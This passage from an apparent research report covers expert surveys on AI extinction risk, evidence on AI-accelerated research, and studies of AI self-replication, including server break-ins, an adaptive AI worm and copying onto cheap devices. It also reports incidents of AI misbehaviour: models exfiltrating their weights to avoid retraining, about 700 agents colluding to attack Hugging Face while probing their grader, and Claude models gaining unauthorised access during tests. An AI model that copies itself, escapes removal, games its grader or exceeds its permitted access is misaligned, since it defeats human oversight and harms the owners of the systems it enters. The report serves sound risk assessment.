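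Other groups give lower numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that participants in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament gave AI about a 3 percent chance of wiping out humanity this century. Kauk notes that the estimates of the tournament's specialists and superforecasters differed by roughly a factor of ten. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that in 2026 the Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus could meet that definition even if no one lost control of AI, but a bloodless takeover would not.

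Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' 2023 question. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. This is a good reason not to count the models' answers as independent evidence, since they probably repeat what people have written, including the surveys themselves.

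### Who answers

Most of the people whom AI Impacts contacts never reply, and critics have concentrated on this. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly objected that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey, and about 10 percent of recipients answered. The 51 percent who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance come to about 760 people, or 4 percent of everyone invited. Strictly speaking, the survey proves only that these people gave that answer. Any broader conclusion assumes that the 90 percent who did not reply have roughly the same views as those who did.

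AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think that respondents to the 2023 survey were representative of AI researchers. The invitation didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, so few could have quit because it asked about extinction. The most useful check concerns people who said they had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to be campaigners, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was also 5 percent.

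That check deals well with the worry that alarmed researchers were overrepresented in the survey, but less well with people like Dreyfus, who refuse on principle to answer. From a small informal poll, AI Impacts estimated that about 10 percent of nonrespondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. At a 15 percent response rate, these objectors would make up 8.5 percent of the people invited. If they would all have answered zero, and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the median for everyone invited falls at about the 45th percentile of the actual responses, which AI Impacts reports is still 5 percent. There would have to be several times as many objectors to bring the median close to zero.

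Some of the measurable biases have the opposite effect, making the results show later dates and less risk. People who did their first degree in Asia answered less often than average, and those who did answer expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and saw more risk. Women also answered less often, and thought both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes less likely.

The sample probably also under-represents staff at leading AI companies, because it is drawn from published authors and those companies publish less than they used to. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half. But these interviews can't fill the gap in the survey, because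 Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented.

In a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The response rate was just 4 percent, so nonresponse is an even bigger problem here. The results are still compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may spend far more time worrying about false information. Among AI Impacts' 2024 respondents, 83 percent considered false information a substantial or extreme concern, while only 46 percent said the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

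### One leader, or AI loose on the networks

None of these pollsters asked whether one AI system would pull far ahead of the others. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came closest in 2021, when they asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. One was the scenario from Bostrom's book, in which a single superintelligence takes over. Others included many AI systems gradually gaining influence, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and no scenario was a clear favorite.

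More recent questions are about power in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM, 23.5 percent of them put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent. Concentrated power was also among the concerns raised most often by the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, as was the fear that progress would speed up in secret. Both descriptions of power would cover a government that used obedient AI to crush its opponents, or a company with a monopoly. So these answers show that experts fear a concentration of power, but not how likely they think it is that one AI system will outpace the rest.

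Nobody asked researchers directly about AI spreading through networks either, so it is impossible to say how many agree with Thickstun that an AI takeover of the internet is unrealistic, or with Ladish that people will soon have no way to stop a rogue AI.

The Delphi study comes closest to providing a figure. Its experts judged "dangerous capabilities" to be among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm within five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists self-replication as one of these capabilities, together with deception, cyberattacks, weapons development and manipulation, so an expert worried only about weapons could have given the same rating as one worried only about self-copying AI. The study also set a low threshold for a catastrophe, which more than $100 billion in losses would meet even if nobody died. Amodei's botnet would meet it, but so might a wave of attacks by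 human criminals using AI as a tool they could switch off at any time. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of reaching this threshold by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual.

One member of the panel did raise the subject unprompted. This expert wrote that if a hundred or two hundred agents were linked across America, Europe and Asia, "no one would know what was going on". Michie's question about takeover did not mention networks, which barely existed in 1972. Kauk's questionnaire lists malicious use as a possible cause of extinction and gives the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as one example. Only language models have answered that questionnaire, and almost none of them chose malicious use.

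## Whether progress is feeding on itself and whether anyone is pulling ahead

Surveys have hardly covered the dispute over whether there will be one leader or many, but since 2025 AI companies and outside researchers have published relevant measurements. The argument for a single leader depends on AI speeding up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself, and on the gains staying with whoever makes them first. By late 2026 there was some evidence on both points, though much of it came from the companies.

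### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, states that Anthropic's AI model Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that agents do most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. In more than 90 percent of the work, agents do large pieces under close direction or work with more autonomy.

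Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the reliability of the 26 percent figure depends on how well Claude judges itself. Even if the figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26 percent of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 percent, the whole would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Under Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole.

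At Anthropic, people are now often the slowest part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that checking code had become the bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues cite a company study in which Claude's sessions spent about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. If people replied instantly, those sessions would finish five times as fast, which gives every company a strong reason to remove people from the process.

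Evidence about the overall pace is harder to interpret. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. In November, according to Pistillo and colleagues, METR judged that internal AI systems were probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Both findings can be true, because METR did not credit AI with the whole increase, and models improve most easily on well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't check METR's judgement properly, because METR published its assessment with most of the decisive evidence blacked out.

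That same month Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A prospectus is a legal document, so the company had reason to be careful, but it also had reason to mention even remote possibilities.

METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier claim in the other direction, made in the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them.

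### The gain needed for progress to sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. But staff at leading laboratories have been doubling or tripling each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

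A faster pace alone is weak evidence that AI progress is feeding on itself. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. But AI led almost none of the research in 2024, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch's estimate from data up to September 2026 was 14 points a year, so published models showed no sign of a second acceleration.

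Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to three numbers. Progress sustains itself if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The first number compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. The economists assume that both have been roughly tripling each year, so they set this number to 1. They set the third number to about 6.5, based on Epoch's data on how scores rise with computing power. The second number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

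To see how close Anthropic was to self-sustaining feedback, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. That works out to about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), while 15 percent a point would have required about a ninefold gain. They concluded that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

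They think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. But an average over the whole period hides any recent rise. The latest point may have added much more to research than the first did, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

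The calculation also treats AI ability as one quantity. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces the first one's share to almost nothing. The total computing power needed falls by about half, then stops falling until somebody improves the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think one is very likely because AI is better at some parts of the work than at others. They also think AI may improve rapidly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while the rest of the economy changes little.

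### If AI did all the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from September 2026, looks further ahead. It has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz. In 2009 Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel that reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

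If AI systems did all AI research, progress would accelerate only if the return to research were above 1, as Eth and Davidson had argued. Cunningham and colleagues set that return to 1, but the estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. If those estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's progress at the 2026 rate would then take about five weeks.

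Putting 1.2 and 1.9 into the economists' formula lowers the gain needed per index point from 15 percent to between 8 and 13 percent. Their estimate of 9 percent is inside that range, so "not currently strong enough" is a best guess with a thin margin. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that AI's contribution has not yet crossed the threshold but is probably approaching it. They report that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

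Limits on computing power and data could hinder an intelligence explosion. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power on experiments and other preparatory work, and 10 percent on final training runs. The limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. It might if small experiments remain a good guide to large models, but nobody has settled which is true. The supply of text on the internet will also grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028, although models can practise programming and mathematics without it.

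Time is another limit, since a large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that ability can head towards infinity on a fixed date only if the time each round of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation of AI needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year. Each generation might bring a larger proportional improvement than the last, so growth could be faster than exponential, but ability would still be finite on any given date. Developers may be able to shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

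### Two research projects without people

All these calculations assume that AI can eventually do a researcher's whole job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, extra money for computing and full access to the web, but it could not look up the answers because they were not online. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

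The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. They spent less than half the credit they had for using the model. They asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times and never got an acceptance. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in nearly all the same ways.

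Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote "AI as Normal Technology" and had a public position to defend. But the low scores are hard to attribute to bias, because the papers exceeded the conference's length limit, and the team published its reviews and many of its records so that others could judge. A better objection is that stronger models have come out since.

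Anthropic has reported a more favourable result on research judgement, with Claude Mythos Preview choosing better than human researchers 64 percent of the time when deciding what to do in AI research, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. But choosing well at one point in a project that people have designed is easier than noticing early that the whole project is failing. For now, the evidence fits a laboratory in which agents do most of the labour and people still decide what to work on. Such a laboratory could move much faster than before, but people would still limit its speed.

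### Short leads in public

No company has stayed in front in the public record, though one might be expected to if its AI research were already feeding on itself. GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median top model had held it for about seven weeks.

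This count is of models, so a company that replaces its own best model adds a change of lead without losing it. But other measures also show a close race. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI, gives ratings from March 2026 based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. Against the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1,424, the figure would be 61 percent. (Votes on chatbot answers are a poor test of who could automate AI research.)

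Open-weight models are also close behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. In the voters' ratings, the closed models' lead grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026.

The short leads show that a method discovered in one laboratory soon turns up in others, or that several find it at once. They also make it more likely that several companies would reach the threshold of strong self-improvement within weeks of each other, which slightly favours the forecasters who expect many systems. But those who expect one leader predict a widening gap only after that threshold, and by the economists' estimate self-improvement isn't that strong yet. Until it is, both sides can expect rivals to overtake one another.

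### Chips, money and unreleased models

A four-month lag also understates the largest companies' advantage, because someone who downloads a model does not get the chips to run it at scale. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers. A university with a ten-thousandth of the chips could run a ten-thousandth as many copies. Chan and colleagues also say the leading AI companies are already investing a larger share of America's national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, which few newcomers could match.

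Even if software progress cannot feed on itself, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software, but it is clearly already under way. It may also be running faster at some companies than at others. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would have roughly three times the other's revenue after a year and around eight times after two. Tenfold annual growth can't last long, and Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep it up. Investors also fund much of these companies' spending, so a company with slower sales growth can keep competing for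 as long as investors are willing to fund it.

Public rankings leave out models that companies keep for themselves. OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, came from a model it had not released. Pistillo and colleagues say that about 10,000 coordinated agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is $1.3 million. Many universities could raise that much, but the model was not for sale. A company that used its best system privately for four months could be well ahead while the public index showed a tie, though a rival might also be using an unreleased model.

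Anthropic expects leads to matter more once models help build their successors. In a May 2026 essay on global AI leadership, it wrote that an early advantage could then compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Cunningham and colleagues also think small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but that the spread of technology could also help keep rivals in balance.

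### Measurements that would separate the two views

The most useful number would be the gain in research from each improvement in AI. Companies could measure it by giving randomly chosen teams an older or a newer model and comparing what they achieve. The economists also want laboratories to publish how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI agents, since outsiders have almost no data on spending on agents. If the gain stayed well below the threshold for several generations of models, a single leader would become much less likely.

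If the gain did cross the threshold, it would become important to track the gap between companies, including their unreleased models. Measuring that gap only in months could hide its growth. If progress became four times as fast for everyone, a follower could still be four months behind, but the gap would have grown from 8 index points to 32. If each point makes researchers 9 percent more productive, an 8-point lead makes them about twice as productive, and a 32-point lead makes them about sixteen times as productive. If a single company were pulling ahead, the gap in points would keep widening. A gap that stayed near 8 points despite much faster progress would be good evidence that many systems were advancing together.

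Experiments on a range of model sizes could show whether small tests still predict what works in large models. If small tests don't, the company with the most chips has an advantage that better methods can't remove. Repeating the test by Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models would show when agents learn to abandon a bad idea, and the team plans to run it on more papers with newer models. Companies choose what to publish about their internal research, and each uses its own measures, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports.

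## What tests and incidents show about AI spreading by itself

Outsiders rely on AI companies for most of the evidence about self-improvement. Evidence about spreading is easier to get, because anyone who can rent a few computers can test whether a model can copy itself. Universities, a small research group, the British government and Anthropic have run such tests.

An AI that spread without human help would need four abilities:

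- copying a model to a machine that is already open to it
- breaking into a machine that is not
- obtaining computing power to run the copies
- keeping the copies running while people try to delete them

By late 2026, AI agents had copied models to open machines many times. They had also broken into machines and installed a model there, but only in tests where researchers had deliberately left weaknesses. They had obtained computing power from simulated sellers and from test machines that came with suitable chips. Hardly anyone had tested whether the copies could survive attempts to remove them.

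### Separate skills

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the research group METR (then called ARC Evals) tested whether the model could spread by earning money, setting up copies of itself and protecting them. The testers gave an agent running GPT-4 a little money, a way to run programs and access to a language model, but it could not spread this way. Later that year the group gave 12 related tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

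UK AISI's RepliBench (2025) is a larger version of the same idea, with 86 tasks in 20 families that cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing copies on other computers and keeping them there. UK AISI ran the tasks in a sealed environment and used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could. After testing five leading models, it concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

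Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. In 15 of the 20 task families, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7 percent of attempts has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. It is fair for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but less fair for a task such as getting past identity checks, where a company may close the account after a few failures.

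UK AISI tested the components separately and never asked a model to carry out the whole sequence. RepliBench is good at ruling out a threat, because a model that can't do one of the necessary steps can't complete the sequence. But a model that passed every task might still fail to combine them.

Scores on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI gave self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first treated it as a threshold for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. A model could therefore do very well on a replication test without that result delaying its release.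 One argument for these changes is that copying files is not dangerous in itself.

### Copying to an open machine

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed a "red line". They had given two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software needed to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reported that one model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and the other in nine. The models surprised the researchers by often shutting down other programs that got in the way, and by restarting the computer to deal with hardware errors.

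Five successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent. The Fudan team's second preprint, in 2025, is stronger evidence because it covered 32 AI systems and hundreds of trials. Eleven of the systems copied themselves, including one with 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. The team said it had followed the same procedure as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had rated the risk from their own models as minimal.

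Fudan's red line and UK AISI's "no credible threat" are compatible because they concern different questions. The Fudan agents already had access to the place where the copy would go, so they did not have to break in, pay for anything or avoid notice. Ordinary software can also copy files. The new result was that a model could work out the steps itself and recover from errors, which is useful to a worm but is only one of the four abilities.

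### Breaking in first

Palisade Research added the break-in in May 2026. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, its researchers told agents to break into a vulnerable server and leave a working model there, in more than 1,000 trials. They counted a trial as a success if the new copy answered requests. These are the results for six of the ten models on the first target:

| Model giving the orders | All runs | Working copies | Share of all runs | Share without refusals |
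|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 29 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 12 | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 124 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 59 | 16 | 27% | 33% |

Palisade's headline figures, in the last column, leave out runs where the model refused to take part. That is reasonable for judging ability, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. The share of all runs better reflects what happened when the researchers simply asked.

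Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents installed the larger Qwen model instead, because outside users can't access the weights of Claude or GPT. The jump from 6 to 81 percent between two versions of Claude therefore shows how fast the skill improved, but not that Claude can escape from Anthropic.

The agents broke into servers more easily than they copied models onto them. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two. The high rate of break-ins probably reflects the weakness of the targets as much as the skill of the agents. Each server had a single simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and it stored login details where real servers rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agents the server's address and gave the server enough memory to run the model. They think the main obstacle outside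 the laboratory would be finding machines that have suitable chips and are also easy to break into.

In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who doubted that a large model could move unnoticed, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected the results to look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring. But he thought this was probably the first time a model had broken into a server and copied itself there. As far as he knew, nobody had done it with a language model outside a laboratory.

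Palisade answers that models are getting better at break-ins anyway, and that its main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. It adds in its paper that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. That comparison somewhat overstates how long the agents would go unnoticed, because many human intruders try to avoid detection, while moving 119 gigabytes is conspicuous.

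Some of the copies then copied themselves. For the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent on the first server to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. With one try at each server, it would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts, but a worm could try many servers. At a 6 percent success rate, a copy that attacked 50 similar machines would make about three new copies, so the number of copies would grow. The number of suitable targets therefore matters more than the success rate on any one of them.

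Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known methods than about an AI acting outside human control. Palisade's experiment fits the worry about criminals better, because a person gave its agents instructions from the start.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that, unlike the Morris worm, generates a separate plan for each machine it meets. The group, led from the University of Toronto, ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip.

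On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the 33-machine network. The paper also gives 73.8 percent as the share of the network exploited, but that is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses. The correct share of the network is 70 percent. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Copies on weak devices did not include the model and relied on hijacked machines with better chips.

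The worm also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. This is the most important result for defenders, because they would have much less time to install fixes if a worm could act on a warning within days. Computer owners had months to install the fix that would have stopped WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, but many had not.

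The researchers gave the worm a lot of help. They built common weaknesses into the machines, and they wrote an elaborate program that broke the work into stages, stored what the model had found and supplied technical knowledge it lacked. Jack Clark of Anthropic noted that the worm also had ready-made tools for the copying step. He multiplied the success rates of the stages and got about 37 percent for a complete attack. The worm reached a larger share of the network than that, presumably because it had a week to keep trying.

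Guan and colleagues call the threat "a present capability". That is fair for a network full of known weaknesses, but it is unclear whether it holds against an alert defender. As a precaution, they left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so a criminal's version might do better. They also withheld the code and some details, so other researchers can't repeat the work without permission. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

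### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm both needed at least one machine with a powerful graphics chip. In Anthropic's study of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman examined whether an AI could spread without one. They focused on models of 30 billion parameters or fewer and found that these could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

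In the best-known part of the study, 15 television boxes ran one model very slowly. The researchers had divided up the model and installed it by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, so this part did not test whether AI can spread by itself. In the replication test, they told GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, to spread an 8-billion-parameter model to eight machines in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2 installed it on all eight in four of five runs and on seven in the other.

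The test did not require GLM-5.2 to break into the machines, although the Chinese article describes them as if the model had captured them. iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), from a Russian technology site, explains that the researchers left out the break-in on purpose because earlier work had shown that small models could manage it. They wanted to test what they considered the hardest step, getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate autonomous replication through commercial data centres.

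A 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. This matters because sceptics cite the variety of devices on the internet as one of the main reasons it is safe, and botnets such as Kimwolf mostly infected similar devices.

The researchers also let each copy pass on notes about what had worked and what had failed. With these notes, the success rate of the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent later. The later copies inherited this improvement although nobody had rewritten the program and the model's weights had not changed. This is a limited kind of evolution, whereas Spafford thought that computer viruses did not evolve. Unlike the programs in Tierra, which evolved through mutations in their code, these copies changed only through the notes they inherited.

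Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability on these simplified tests by the end of 2026. They added only that small models able to spread with their own weights "may be possible soon after". Even if small models match GLM-5.2 by then, somebody would still have to show that one can break into a computer, install itself and run well enough on weak hardware to repeat the process.

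Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make" (Geo News, 2026). He called the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He is right about the televisions, but his remark is less convincing as a reply to the replication test, which worked nearly every time, though on more convenient machines.

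Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), he acknowledged that the conditions were controlled, but was troubled that a worm could improvise ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the summer's incidents, but warned against treating it as a prediction. "It's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", she said, according to Geo News. None of the experiments show how likely the scenario is, because they measure what an agent can do after someone has given it the task and the targets.

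### Surviving removal

RepliBench includes tasks on keeping access to a computer, and models did badly on them in 2025. Tests of copying have since become much more realistic, but tests of removing the copies have not. Palisade stopped its longest chain after three successful copies, when the last one could still attack. The study therefore doesn't show how long the copies would have lasted if somebody had been looking for them.

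Past botnets give a rough idea of how fast defenders could remove a worm. When internet providers isolated customers with infected devices, they cleared 92 percent of Mirai infections in 14 days, according to iXBT. At that rate, the number of infected devices halves about every four days, so a worm would have to double faster than that to keep growing.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on cheap devices to have "a doubling time of days", which may or may not be faster than people can remove it. Mirai was unusually easy to remove because restarting a device cleared it, and most internet providers do not isolate infected customers. But people would have far more time to respond to a worm that takes days to double than they had with Slammer in 2003. The researchers think AI botnets might learn to get round such defences, but their experiments did not test this.

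### Without being told

In all the experiments so far, researchers told the agents to spread. The evidence is mixed on whether an agent would do so on its own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its tests.

Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves under pressure. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave models control of a group of computers and put the models under operational strain, and more than half of them tried. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model then had a chance to copy its weights out, it took the chance in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training.

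These results support part of Omohundro's argument about backup copies, but they depend on situations that researchers designed to bring the behaviour out. Agents that almost never try to copy themselves in ordinary use could still be a problem if companies run millions of them, since a rate of one in a million would produce several attempts.

### The incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that agents can break into a real company without anyone asking them to. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program grading them worked. An agent with that goal might break in, but it would have little reason to leave a copy of itself behind.

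The scale of the cooperation surprised many people, and it may not be typical. In SecurityWeek, Kovacs described other tests of groups of agents, in which agents tended to drop information that only they had when the rest of the group seemed to agree on something else. A large swarm that behaved this way could still make poor decisions.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped to run the tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. The security company Sophos noted that, in one incident, a software package that an agent had made public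 reached 15 outside systems. The package did not contain the model.

There is no public report of an agent installing a lasting copy of itself outside its developer's control. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents ran code on the company's servers, but the models directing them apparently stayed on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could still shut them down.

Somebody may have missed such a copy. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 test records, but the scan missed some records of tests in which Claude had internet access. A further search in August found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A model copying its own weights would leave larger traces than an ordinary break-in, but someone would have to check for them to find them.

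## How past forecasts fared and why researchers changed their minds

Most forecasts about AI spreading through networks cannot be scored yet, but the dates in many older forecasts about machines matching people have passed. Most of those dates were much too early. More recently, AI has done particular tasks years before researchers expected.

### The dated forecasts

Herbert Simon, who helped write one of the first AI programs, and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, made the most famous early forecasts. Later writers often quote these forecasts without their context, so Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

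| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
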